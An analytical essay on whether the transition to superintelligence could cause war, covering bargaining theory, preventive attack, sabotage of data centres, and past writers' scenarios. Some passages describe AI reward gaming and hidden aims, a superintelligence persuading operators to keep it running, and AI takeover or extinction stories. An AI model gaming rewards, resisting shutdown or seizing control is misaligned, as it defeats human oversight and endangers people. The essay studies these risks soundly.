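# Violence in the transition to advanced AI and in the world after it

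## What would count as a violent transition to advanced AI?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) here means computer systems that match or surpass people at most mental work. Many researchers expect such systems within a few decades, and some expect them within a few years. These systems could shift power between states, between governments and citizens, and between people and machines, and shifts of power have often brought war. Whether this shift would bring war is a narrower question than whether advanced AI is dangerous, and writers who discuss it use some of the terms in different ways.

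### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. This is the definition in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, requires only the level of the median person. OpenAI's charter emphasises economic impact, which leaves it unclear which tasks qualify, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. People can therefore agree on the facts about today's systems and still disagree on whether AGI exists, and a few researchers think it already does.

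Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every cognitive task. Genewein and colleagues define it more strictly, as AI that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time.

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its makers or users did not intend. It can arise because developers train systems with rewards that only approximate what they want, and capable systems often find other ways to earn the reward. It can also stay hidden, since many aims produce the same good behaviour in training.

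An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI ability that occurs because AI systems improve AI systems. I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, arguing that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design a still better one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) models a system's ability, A, as growing at a rate of k·Aʳ, where k is a constant. If r equals 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, ability reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this, because some limit would intervene first. He also shows that ability could outgrow every exponential curve without becoming infinite at a finite date, for instance if it grew at a rate of A·log A.

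In its looser and more common sense, which doesn't require infinite growth, a singularity is a point at which AI drives change so fast that life afterward is hard to predict beforehand. Vernor Vinge wrote in a 1983 essay, quoted in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), that "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". For the study of war, the shape of the growth curve probably matters less than how far the leader gets ahead. Faster self-improvement gives the leading system a larger advantage over a rival a few months behind, and Ord warns that this makes a winner-take-all contest more likely.

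As of December 2026, AI is well short of superintelligence but far more capable than most people expected a few years ago. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams 2026). Genewein and colleagues give examples more relevant to war. AI has found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and has translated a program of 500,000 lines into another language in under two weeks. AI also writes code and runs experiments to help develop its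 successors. AI researchers remain divided on whether that will lead to an intelligence explosion, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

### Violence during the transition and after it

Large-scale violence is organised physical force that kills a thousand or more people in a year. The threshold is a convention, but it is more precise than the word "conflict". A war between China and the United States over Taiwan, the source of a large share of the world's advanced chips, would almost certainly meet it. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a forum post on how AGI might change relations between states, describes a scenario in which rivals use undetectable AI to wear each other down through many small acts of sabotage. Such sabotage could cause large financial losses and still fall below the threshold.

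The transition is the period between AI that speeds up its own development and a settled order in which superintelligence exists. It has arguably begun, because AI engineering now depends so much on coding agents. A war during this period need not be about AI. People feared a conflict over Taiwan before there was any AI race, and Rendall and colleagues argue only that a race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war. The transition counts as violent only if AI causes fighting that would not otherwise have happened, or makes fighting much worse. A death toll alone cannot establish this, so the claim also needs an account of how AI turned a dispute into a war.

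Violence after the transition needs to be treated separately, because the same development could cause a war and then end war altogether. *The Singleton Paradox*, an article from Marine Corps University, considers a singleton, meaning a single decision-maker at the top of the world order that no one can successfully challenge. An AI in that position might free civilisation from war, but it might also set off a catastrophic war between those who have a working singleton and those still trying to build one. Both could happen, with the war during the transition and the peace after it, so someone who predicts that superintelligence will abolish war could still expect a violent transition.

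### Who would fight whom

It is more useful to classify possible conflicts by whose aims are opposed than by whether humans or machines do the fighting. Two states that send autonomous drones against each other, for example, are fighting a war between states, even though the weapons are new.

War between states is the most familiar case. A government that fears being overtaken by another might launch a preventive attack, striking now because it expects its rival to be much stronger later. A conflict between AI and humans would require AI systems that had aims of their own and people who stood in the way. Citizens might take up arms against the companies that build AI or the officials who give it authority, particularly during a handover, the deliberate transfer of governing power from humans to AI systems. Rulers might use AI against their own people to seize or keep power. AI systems with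 different aims might also fight each other while people looked on or got in the way. Genewein and colleagues can imagine some superintelligences organised through extreme cooperation and others through market-like competition, but they consider it unclear what such societies would look like.

A real event could belong to several of these kinds at once. Lukas Gloor, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, suggests that a superintelligence might send copies of its code to foreign governments that have little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. A conflict between an AI and its makers would then also be a war between states. In the comments under *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, its author expects that if one group within a country suddenly pulls far ahead, either the group will become the government or the government will take control of it while it still can.

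Some catastrophes involve no fight. Rendall and colleagues worry more that a misaligned superintelligence would use up resources people need than that it would be hostile. They borrow Stephen Hawking's comparison with the builder of a hydroelectric dam who floods an anthill without malice towards ants. Another commenter under the forum post objects that its picture of rival states is too optimistic. The commenter argues that governments running ever more powerful AI, in the mistaken belief that it will obey them, would cause everyone's sudden death before the wars they had planned for could take place. If an AI deliberately killed people who had no chance to resist, that would be a massacre and would count as large-scale violence, but deaths that were a side effect of its other projects would not, however many there were. The difference matters for prevention because deterrence and treaties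 influence parties that weigh the costs of fighting, and they offer little protection from a system that never expects a fight.

Conversely, people could lose power without anyone dying. A superintelligence might persuade its operators to leave it running, or a government might give up authority in small steps, each of them useful. Someone who cares about human control could regard that as the worst outcome, but it would not count as violent.

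### Why the parties might fail to settle

Wars destroy things that the two sides could have divided between them. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), a political science paper that writers on AI and war still cite, starts from this fact. If both sides know that fighting will cause losses, there should be some settlement that both prefer to war, and an explanation of war has to show what keeps them from reaching one.

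Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner takes the whole prize, and fighting costs each side 10. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A will refuse any split that gives it less than 50, and B will refuse any split that gives A more than 70, since that leaves B less than 30. Both sides prefer any split between these limits to war, and Fearon calls this the bargaining range. With the prize scaled to 1, it runs from p − c_A to p + c_B, where p is A's chance of winning and the c's are the costs, so its width is the sum of the two costs. War has a positive expected value for both sides in this example, but both would still do better to settle. Expecting to gain more than they lose therefore doesn't explain why two sides go to war, although wars are commonly explained this way.

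The argument assumes that there is some true probability of victory, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide what is in dispute. It also treats each side as a single rational actor. Fearon leaves out cases where leaders benefit from war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, although he thinks such cases matter a great deal in practice.

Changing the numbers shows how AI might affect the risk of war. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* argues that AGI would lower the cost of war, because software costs nothing to copy and because leaders may believe that a war begun in cyberspace will stay there. If the cost to each side falls from 10 to 2, the range of deals that both sides prefer to war shrinks to between 58 and 62, which leaves much less room for error. If the cost is still 10 but A is certain to win, war is worth 90 to A and −10 to B.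 B will then accept any split, even one that leaves it nothing, so the two sides avoid war and A takes at least 90. The forum post predicts a similar outcome if AI improves very fast and one country gains a permanent lead. War would become unlikely, and everyone else would depend on that country's goodwill.

One reason rational parties miss the range is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each can gain by bluffing. Suppose B has private reasons to put its own chance of winning at 0.7, while A still puts its own at 0.6. B now wants at least 60 and A at least 50, and no division of 100 satisfies both. Frank talk would help if either side could believe the other. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost sure that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side even odds if it attacked at once. Japan had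 used excellent intelligence on Russian weaknesses to plan its attack, and revealing the plan to convince the Russians might have ruined it.

War can follow even when the two sides agree on the odds of winning. Suppose A doesn't know whether war would cost B 10 or 30. B will accept a demand for 70 either way. B will accept a demand for 90 only if its cost is 30, and otherwise there will be a war, which is worth 50 to A. The larger demand gets A more on average if B's cost is more likely to be 30 than 10 in A's view, so A may rationally accept an almost even chance of war. AI could make such misjudgements more common. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that a state might enter a confrontation unaware that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems.

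Bargaining can also fail because of a commitment problem, in which one side cannot bind its future self to keep a deal that both sides would prefer to war. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Both would rather live in peace than duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. In the example, suppose A's chance of winning rises to 0.75 if it strikes first and falls to 0.45 if B does. Striking first is then worth 65 to A and 45 to B. These values add up to 110, so under any split at least one side is tempted to attack. Fearon doubts that this temptation has often caused war by itself. He observes that even in July 1914 leaders did not reason in such stark terms, and he thinks first-strike advantages mainly narrow the bargaining range and so aggravate other disputes. He gives more weight to preventive war, which also arises from a commitment problem.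 *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) finds a common mechanism behind both, in which bargaining can break down when power shifts so far and so fast that the side about to grow stronger cannot credibly promise enough to its rival. An intelligence explosion could produce such a shift.

The last possible explanation is a prize that cannot be divided, such as a throne. If A must have all 100 or nothing, whoever would get nothing prefers to fight. Fearon accepts the logic but finds it less convincing than the other two explanations, because states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues. Powell goes further and argues that the two sides could draw lots with the same odds they would have in a war, such as 60 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B. Both would do better on average because they would avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser of the draw might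 go to war anyway, which makes this a commitment problem too. A decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, looks like an indivisible prize, because two rivals cannot both have it. On Powell's reasoning, they could still agree to share what it brings, but whoever held it could break the agreement and no one would be strong enough to stop them.

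## How have writers on the singularity treated violence?

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1962) asked what would happen if the United States and the Soviet Union each built a machine cleverer than any person. He warned that such machines could come into conflict, so he wanted there to be only one in the long run, under the control of the United Nations. He wasn't very worried, though, because the two machines could hold a summit conference by satellite, and he presumed that they would decide to join into a single machine. He called this "a possible route to world government".

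Good gives the idea only a few lines. He doesn't explain why each government would let its most valuable machine merge with the enemy's, when it might have preferred to switch off its own machine or attack the other's. He also gives no reason why machines with different makers would have the same goals. Later writers took the dangers more seriously, but they disagree about which is the main one, and most of them overlook some of the people who might do the fighting.

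### A machine to keep under control

Elsewhere Good treats the danger as a matter of giving the machine the right aims. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that an intelligence explosion would lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that people should give them the aim of serving human beings. His best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Someone had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world, and Good suggests a million times that for the machine, though he is unsure whether the value would be positive or negative. The bad outcome he mentions there is that people might become redundant, and he doesn't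 suggest that they might fight over the machine.

The Singularity Institute, a research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later put the engineering view more sharply, dismissing the idea of robots that rebel out of resentment as science fiction. Like Rendall and colleagues after it, the Institute worried more about indifference than malice. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), probably the best-known book on the subject, also devotes much of its length to the problem of control, and Bostrom asks whether the first project to succeed could gain a decisive strategic advantage and form a singleton.

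Treating extinction as an engineering failure shows how a catastrophe could happen without an enemy, and it gives researchers something to work on. But it leaves out everyone except the engineers and their machine, including governments that learn a rival is close to success and citizens who distrust the laboratory. Solving the engineering problem might even make war between states more likely. An obedient superintelligence would give its makers the power that a rival fears, while the rival has some reason to hope that an uncontrollable one would fail or turn on its makers.

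### A race into the unknown

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea. Vinge argued that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and wrote that the physical extinction of the human race was one possible result but might not be the scariest. He also repeated a suggestion by the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler that governments with such technology might decide they no longer needed citizens, but he didn't consider whether the citizens would fight back.

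He argues that competition makes the singularity impossible to prevent. Every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, he writes, so a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". In his view, the work would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. This explains why frightened people would press on, which the engineering view does not. It also makes treaties look futile, perhaps too quickly, since governments have sometimes agreed to limit weapons that each of them wanted. The argument leaves out other responses to competition, since a government that expects to lose could also sabotage the leader, bargain with it or attack it.

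A few years later, in a reply to critics, Vinge imagined two states with rival military programmes, each convinced that whoever reached superintelligence first would win for good. Each would spy on the other with improving technology, and both would take enormous risks in the last hours of the race. He thought this was one of the few developments that might cause human extinction, but he presented it as a story idea and didn't work out what either government would do.

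One of those critics, the economist Robin Hanson, objected to Vinge's claim that people cannot know what a world of superhuman minds would be like. He thought the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that stopped many clever people from thinking seriously beyond a certain point. Vinge kept his intuition but agreed that speculation was worthwhile, and said it would be a matter of life and death if the change came slowly. Hanson's objection is strongest for the transition. Even if people cannot understand the aims of a superintelligence, the generals and voters in the years before it will be ordinary people, and historians know a good deal about how frightened people behave.

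Ben Zweibelson writes for military readers about a similarly unknowable future. The title of his *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (2023) comes from Elon Musk's remark that human speech will sound to a computer like the slow songs of whales. In most armed forces that use AI, a person still approves every significant action, which officers call having a "human in the loop". In some newer systems, the machine acts by itself while a human "on the loop" supervises and can step in. Zweibelson expects people to fall off the loop entirely because they are too slow. War, which humans have always waged for human purposes, might then become something they cannot comprehend. Even without soldiers, such a war could still have human populations among its targets.

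Zweibelson is clearer than most writers about the years before superintelligence. He expects states to keep up an arms race in AI because each assumes that its competitors will build whatever it does not. He also thinks that a war fought with AI short of general intelligence could throw society back into a new Stone Age, which would prevent a singularity. In 2023 he thought general AI was decades away, if it was possible at all. But in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson (2026) expects AI to exceed human cognitive ability within a decade and to disrupt strategic thought immediately and totally. Such predictions may stop officers from preparing to refight the last war, but they give them little to plan for instead, since nobody can prepare for a war whose purposes are incomprehensible.

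### Mass destruction for small groups

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried less about machines' goals than about what a few people could do. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote that building nuclear weapons had long required rare materials and closely guarded information. Robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would require neither, so knowledge alone would be enough to cause harm, and their products could copy themselves, so one attack could keep spreading. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He recalled a novel in which a molecular biologist releases a plague to avenge his murdered family, and he thought it lucky that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had been a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

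Kaczynski had already attacked people he blamed for technological progress, with bombs that killed three people over 17 years and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy condemned the attacks but found some merit in Kaczynski's reasoning about intelligent machines. Kaczynski thought people might drift into depending on machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. Or a small elite might keep control of the machines and no longer need everyone else. A ruthless elite could exterminate the masses, while a more humane one could lower the birth rate until they died out. Joy also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected competing robot industries to drive up the price of matter and energy until people could no longer afford to live. Moravec thought governments could delay this for a long time by taxing the robots' output.

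None of these stories contains a war, although an elite that exterminated a population would be committing large-scale violence. Joy's own warning about small groups concerns the transition, because it requires only the technologies that lead towards superintelligence. He also took prevention more seriously than Vinge did. In a lecture described in the newspaper article *Manifest Technology*, he suggested the Pugwash conferences on arms control, which began in 1957, as a model, but regretted that they had started about 15 years too late. Diplomacy between governments is an odd remedy for a danger that comes from individuals, though, unless the governments also agree to watch their own citizens closely.

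### De Garis's war over whether to build

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who built what he called artificial brains, thought people would kill each other over whether to create superintelligence at all. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), he expected this question to become the main issue of global politics. He described the war in full in *The Artilect War*, a 2001 manuscript that he published as a book in 2005. At the time, he believed he was the only person predicting that advanced AI would probably lead to a major war.

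De Garis's argument starts from the size of the gap between people and future machines, which he calls artilects, short for "artificial intellects". In a later paper under the same title, he estimates that a brain has 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, and that each connection handles about 10 bits a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits a second. He calculates that a hand-held machine storing one bit on every atom could process 10⁴⁰ bits a second, a trillion trillion times as much. De Garis knew that processing speed is not the same as intelligence, but he expected neuroscience to supply what was missing. He also thought that artilects would be too complex to design. Engineers would have to evolve them by making random changes and keeping whatever worked, so nobody could predict how the artilects would behave. On this view, the only way to be certain that artilects will never exterminate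 humanity is never to build them.

De Garis predicts that people will divide according to their values over whether to build godlike minds, which he calls artilects. Cosmists see building them as humanity's destiny and consider a single artilect worth a trillion trillion human beings. Terrans refuse to accept any risk to the human species. Both positions can justify killing on an enormous scale. A Terran who believes that the Cosmists are endangering billions of lives will regard killing a few million of them as justified, while a Cosmist will regard the fate of one primitive species on one small planet as unimportant. De Garis was drawn to both sides. He described himself as a Terran in public and a Cosmist in private, and he continued to build artificial brains.

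In de Garis's argument, timing turns a deep disagreement into a war. The Terrans can win only before artilects exist, so they have to strike first. The Cosmists foresee this and arm themselves in advance. This is a preventive war caused by a commitment problem, because the Cosmists could not convincingly promise to keep a deal that limited machine intelligence to some safe level.

De Garis does consider such a deal. He imagines that household robots become cleverer every year until some do serious harm, perhaps by poisoning their owners or causing a financial crash. The public demands a limit, and the United Nations tries to impose one. Countries that depend on the industry, perhaps including Japan, resist at first. Almost every government eventually accepts the limit, but by then a person may be able to build an artilect in a basement. Governments spy on suspected Cosmists and drive them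 out of universities, and fanatics assassinate some of them. The survivors form a secret society and try to set up a colony in space, where they can work on artilects and weapons. In the later paper, the Terrans seize control of a world government and begin a purge, and the Cosmists, who expected it, hit back at once.

The prediction of billions of deaths has a much weaker basis. De Garis draws a line through the death tolls of major wars, from 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars to 20 million in the First World War and between 50 and 100 million in the Second, and extends it to the late twenty-first century. Three wars are too few to establish a trend, and he chose them himself. The Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed perhaps 20 million people in the mid-nineteenth century, does not fit the line, and neither does the absence of any comparable war since 1945. His starting figures are also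 uncertain. The paper puts political deaths in the twentieth century at about 300 million, while *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, an essay that makes the same argument, puts them at about 200 million. Late twenty-first-century weapons might well be able to kill billions, which is a reason to think such a war is possible but little evidence that it will happen.

De Garis's evidence that humanity would split evenly is no better. He used to ask lecture audiences whether they would build artilects, and each side usually got between 40 and 60 per cent of the vote. Raising a hand in a lecture hall carries no risk, so it is little evidence of whether someone would fight. De Garis himself expected most people to side with the Terrans once the danger felt real. A small minority facing nearly every government on earth would normally lose quickly, which is presumably why he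 includes some of the world's richest and most powerful people among the Cosmists.

The war also depends on slow progress, as de Garis admits. People need decades of visibly improving machines to take sides, organise and arm. If an intelligence explosion came easily, artilects could escape human control in seconds and the debate would no longer matter. In 2001 he thought this unlikely for the next 50 years or so, because scientists would first have to work out the brain piece by piece. AI has since improved without that understanding of the brain, through the training of large networks on text and other data. That leaves less time for opposing camps to form, though it does not rule out violence by smaller groups.

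Other researchers were often scornful. Fandom's *Hugo de Garis*, a wiki article, quotes Chris Malcolm calling the scenario "entertaining science fiction horror stories". That is a fair description of the details, but it doesn't address the argument about timing. A better objection is that de Garis allows for too few positions. Many people want useful AI but oppose superintelligence, or would accept superintelligence under some governments and not others, and they can bargain with both extremes. De Garis does recognize that the public might regard the builders themselves as the threat, a possibility that writers on control and on races tend to miss.

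### Ways of avoiding the fight

The Cosmists and Terrans could separate. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, compares de Garis's Cosmists with Moravec's idea that AI systems might move into space and leave the earth alone for a while, bringing temporary stability. De Garis doubted that distance would reassure anyone, because artilects could always come back. In his scenario, the Terrans threaten to destroy any colony that declares independence.

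Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) suggests another way out, in which humans merge with machines. Danaylov (2009), in *Dawn of the Kill-Bots*, quotes Kurzweil's description of the singularity as the merger of biological thinking with technology, in a world that is "still human" but has gone beyond its biological roots. If everybody merged, there would be no separate machines for unaltered people to fear, and no unaltered people. De Garis replied that this could work only if everyone changed at the same speed. He thought millions or even billions of people would refuse, and that they would hate a neighbour with a machine in his head all the more because he looked normal. Vinge similarly worried that machines that amplify human intelligence might create "a rather sinister elite". The merger would therefore offer no protection while only some people had gone through it.

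Vinge was more hopeful about what might come later. In his replies to critics, he suggested that superhuman minds might compete as bacteria do, by exchanging genetic material, or as companies do, when the winners take over what the losers know and few participants die. Good's two machines joining at their summit conference belong to the same tradition, as does the peaceful singleton in *The Singleton Paradox*. Unlike the others, these writers recognize that superintelligence could remove some causes of war. But they don't explain how armed and suspicious governments would come to accept the settlement they describe. Someone who believed that the transition would lead to permanent peace could also justify a great deal of killing to bring it about.

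Danaylov draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He expects the potential for conflict to grow as the singularity approaches, both because advanced weapons will spread to more states and groups and because people will disagree about whether to continue toward it. He imagines an alliance of Muslim, Christian and Jewish fundamentalists against the machines and their supporters. He also points out that a large enough war could destroy the ability to develop AI further, and so delay or prevent the singularity, a possibility that forecasts often leave out.

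### Scenarios for the transition

More recent writers have tried to describe the coming years step by step. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) tells five stories in which AI leads to the killing of all or almost all humans. It sorts them by who intended to kill: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, or an AI. Critch and Tsimerman wrote the stories for people who hear that AI could cause extinction and ask how. They present them as avoidable possibilities and don't estimate how likely each one is.

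The story about companies is the most unusual. By 2029, robotics firms own mines and factories that can build more robots without outside help. Legislatures cannot agree on how to regulate them, and employees become more loyal to their firms than to their countries. When foreign spy drones approach one firm's site, the firm destroys them and then attacks drone facilities abroad without permission. Its own government sends in the police, and the firm responds with a secret cyberattack. The government traces the attack and uses military force. Robotics firms elsewhere become frightened and begin fighting their own governments. Finally, one firm vaccinates its staff against a deadly pathogen and releases it, hoping to trade the vaccine for safety. The negotiations fail and most of humanity dies.

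Critch and Tsimerman don't explain why the negotiations fail when both sides would gain from a deal. A commitment problem could be the reason, since the firm would know in advance that nothing would protect it from punishment once it had handed over the vaccine. Their story about states has a similar gap. Automation makes countries less dependent on trade, leaders program strict red lines into their drone fleets to look tough, and one automatic counterattack sets off another. The leaders cannot turn back, partly because they would look weak to their voters. That motive is plausible in a border clash but harder to believe when the voters themselves are dying.

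In the story about AI, two systems take over the internet and announce that they are in charge. A minority of people, but more than a few per cent, accept them as a government, and a world war breaks out between those people and everyone else. The side that accepted AI rule wins with the machines' help. Its members live comfortably until the machines no longer need them and use them as raw material. In another story, individual killers rehearse their attack in simulated worlds until they have removed every flaw. Even the story in which nobody intends to wipe out humanity includes organised killing. Robots that own most of the economy cover farmland with solar panels, and machines kill the people who protest violently before most of the rest starve.

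Because Critch and Tsimerman chose only stories that end with nearly everyone dead, they leave out wars that kill ten million people and then stop. Such a war would need fewer things to go wrong. They also describe in one sentence *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of recent years, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It predicts the next few years of AI development in detail and leads to a decision near the end of 2027, during the transition, that determines whether humanity dies out.

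Some of the founding texts on the singularity skip the transition, but other writers describe it. Good moves almost directly from the first ultraintelligent machine to its value for humanity. Vinge predicts in 1993 that the human era will end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrives, but when he asks what will happen in the first month or two, he can offer only an analogy with the rise of humankind. De Garis, however, wrote a book about the years before artilects, Danaylov expected those years to be dangerous, and Critch and Tsimerman describe them in nearly every story.

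A narrower and more convincing complaint is that the writers who do cover the transition make governments and publics behave as their plots require. Legislatures deadlock so that a company has time to arm, and populations divide into two camps so that there can be a war. These things could happen, but the writers seldom compare them with what governments and crowds have done in earlier crises. De Garis is a partial exception, since he likens his two camps to the capitalists and communists of the Cold War. That comparison should have troubled him, because those camps also held incompatible beliefs and had the weapons to destroy each other, yet they never fought the great war each feared.

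## Would a state attack a rival to stop it reaching superintelligence first?

Fearon and Powell attribute preventive war to a commitment problem, in which a state that is about to grow stronger cannot bind itself to keep a deal with its rival. A model with a single round of bargaining cannot fully show this problem, because it depends on what each side can still promise after power has shifted.

### The arithmetic of waiting

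Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100 in each of ten periods. The winner of a war keeps the prize for good, and each side loses 10 by fighting. B would win a war today with probability 0.4. Tomorrow A will have much better AI, and B's chance will fall to 0.05 and stay there.

If B attacks now, war is worth 0.4 × 1,000 − 10 = 390 to it. If B waits, A can offer it the whole 100 today, but from tomorrow A has no reason to give B more than B could get by fighting, which is 0.05 × 900 − 10 = 35. The best peace A can credibly offer is worth 135, so B attacks. Both sides would have done better if A had given B 400 over the ten periods, since A would have kept 600 and war is worth only 590 to it. But A can give only 100 today, and it would be strong enough to refuse by the time the other 300 was due.

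If the prize lasts for only two periods, B does not attack, because war is worth 0.4 × 200 − 10 = 70 to B and A can immediately offer up to 100. With three periods, war is worth 0.4 × 300 − 10 = 110, which is more than the 100 A can offer, so B attacks.

The size and speed of the shift matter too. In the ten-period case, B would keep the peace if its chance of winning fell only to 0.35, because peace would then be worth 405. It would also keep the peace if its chance fell to 0.05 in steps of 0.05 a period, because A could offer it enough in each period to prevent an attack. The case for attack therefore depends on believing that the rival's advantage will be large, sudden and lasting.

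B doesn't have to be certain of this. Suppose it thinks A's breakthrough has only a one in four chance of coming tomorrow, and that otherwise the odds will stay as they are. Waiting is then worth about 371, which is still less than 390. A one in four chance is enough because B's losses from fighting are so small in this example. If those losses were more than 300, B would wait even if it were sure of the shift.

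### RAND's estimate of the danger

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a report from the American research institute RAND, applies similar reasoning to AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists the report's four main variables: what kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. The last includes the fear that a stronger rival would make extreme demands without fighting. In the example, the first variable is the fall from 0.4 to 0.05, the second is B's chance of winning today, and the third is the cost of 10. The example assumes the fourth, since A takes everything it can as soon as it is able to.

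After examining three scenarios, the RAND researchers conclude that the probability of war is low. They think an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than an attack to prevent one. An earlier working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reaches the same conclusion.

The leader would be the likelier attacker, even though the state that is behind has more to fear. Suppose B has not attacked, and A's lead will last only one period before B's chance of winning returns to 0.4. While A is ahead, war is worth 0.95 × 900 − 10 = 845 to it. If A does not attack, it can expect at most 590 from peace, because B will soon be able to demand much more. A permanent lead would make A less likely to attack, since it could get 865 without fighting.

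The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 to 1949. But it had few bombs in those years, and a war would have meant fighting a huge Soviet army in Europe. A state might think a monopoly on superintelligence would be easier to enforce.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from the RAND report that although advisers want leaders to understand how powerful AI may become, leaders who believe it will be decisive are more likely to use force. He adds that the danger is smaller if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because a government that is behind can then expect to catch up. Recent progress in AI research doesn't settle how quickly AI will spread, since an army takes much longer to change its equipment and training than a company takes to release a new model.

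### Attacks on reactors and data centres

The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the three targets had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Governments have been more cautious with large powers. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and Soviet officials hinted at an attack in 1969, when China already had a few weapons, but neither country went ahead. A contest between the United States and China over AI looks more like the two cases involving China. The attacks that did happen had mixed results, since Iraq expanded its nuclear effort in secret after 1981.

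The largest data centres are easier to find than a hidden laboratory because they cover a lot of land and use as much electricity as a city. States have already hit data centres in wartime. Microsoft reported that an early Russian missile attack in 2022 targeted the Ukrainian government's data centre. Ukraine kept its services running by moving data to servers abroad. During the 2026 war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain.

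These attacks show that a combatant may treat data centres as targets and that fairly cheap weapons can damage them. But the attacks are weak evidence that a state would start a war over AI, because both wars had begun for other reasons and neither attacker was trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Amazon's sites were also in Gulf countries, whereas bombing a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power.

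Ukraine's experience also suggests that a strike on the machines that trained an AI model may come too late, because a finished model, like other data, is easy to copy. To strike before training has finished, the attacker would need good information about what the rival is building. The attacker could still slow the rival by destroying the chips it needs to run many copies of the model.

### A threat of sabotage to keep the peace

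Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that the threat of attack could prevent a race for dominance. They called the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and put everyone in danger. They therefore expect the threatened state to disable the project, perhaps by secretly spoiling the training of a model and, if that fails, by physically damaging the data centre. Since each side knows that the other would do this, neither should try to gain a monopoly.

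In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a critique for RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat of attack is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also see no obvious point at which to attack, and doubt that spies could provide information reliable enough to justify a war. If one side reached superintelligence before the other noticed, it could prevent the attack. Each side would have to watch the other with an intensity close to paranoia, in what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr later summarised these objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

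Covert sabotage partly overcomes the first objection. An attacker might need to interfere with only the few projects closest to superintelligence, and it could do so without missiles. But a company that loses one training run can start another, so the attacker would have to succeed repeatedly. Secret sabotage would also deter no one, and if it were discovered, it might start the war the attacker meant to avoid.

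In a reply to critics, Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, argue that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them, according to Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). If that is true, reassurance will fail and a threat may be the best option left. Patell and Guest object that the reply doesn't address whether a state could deliberately build such trust.

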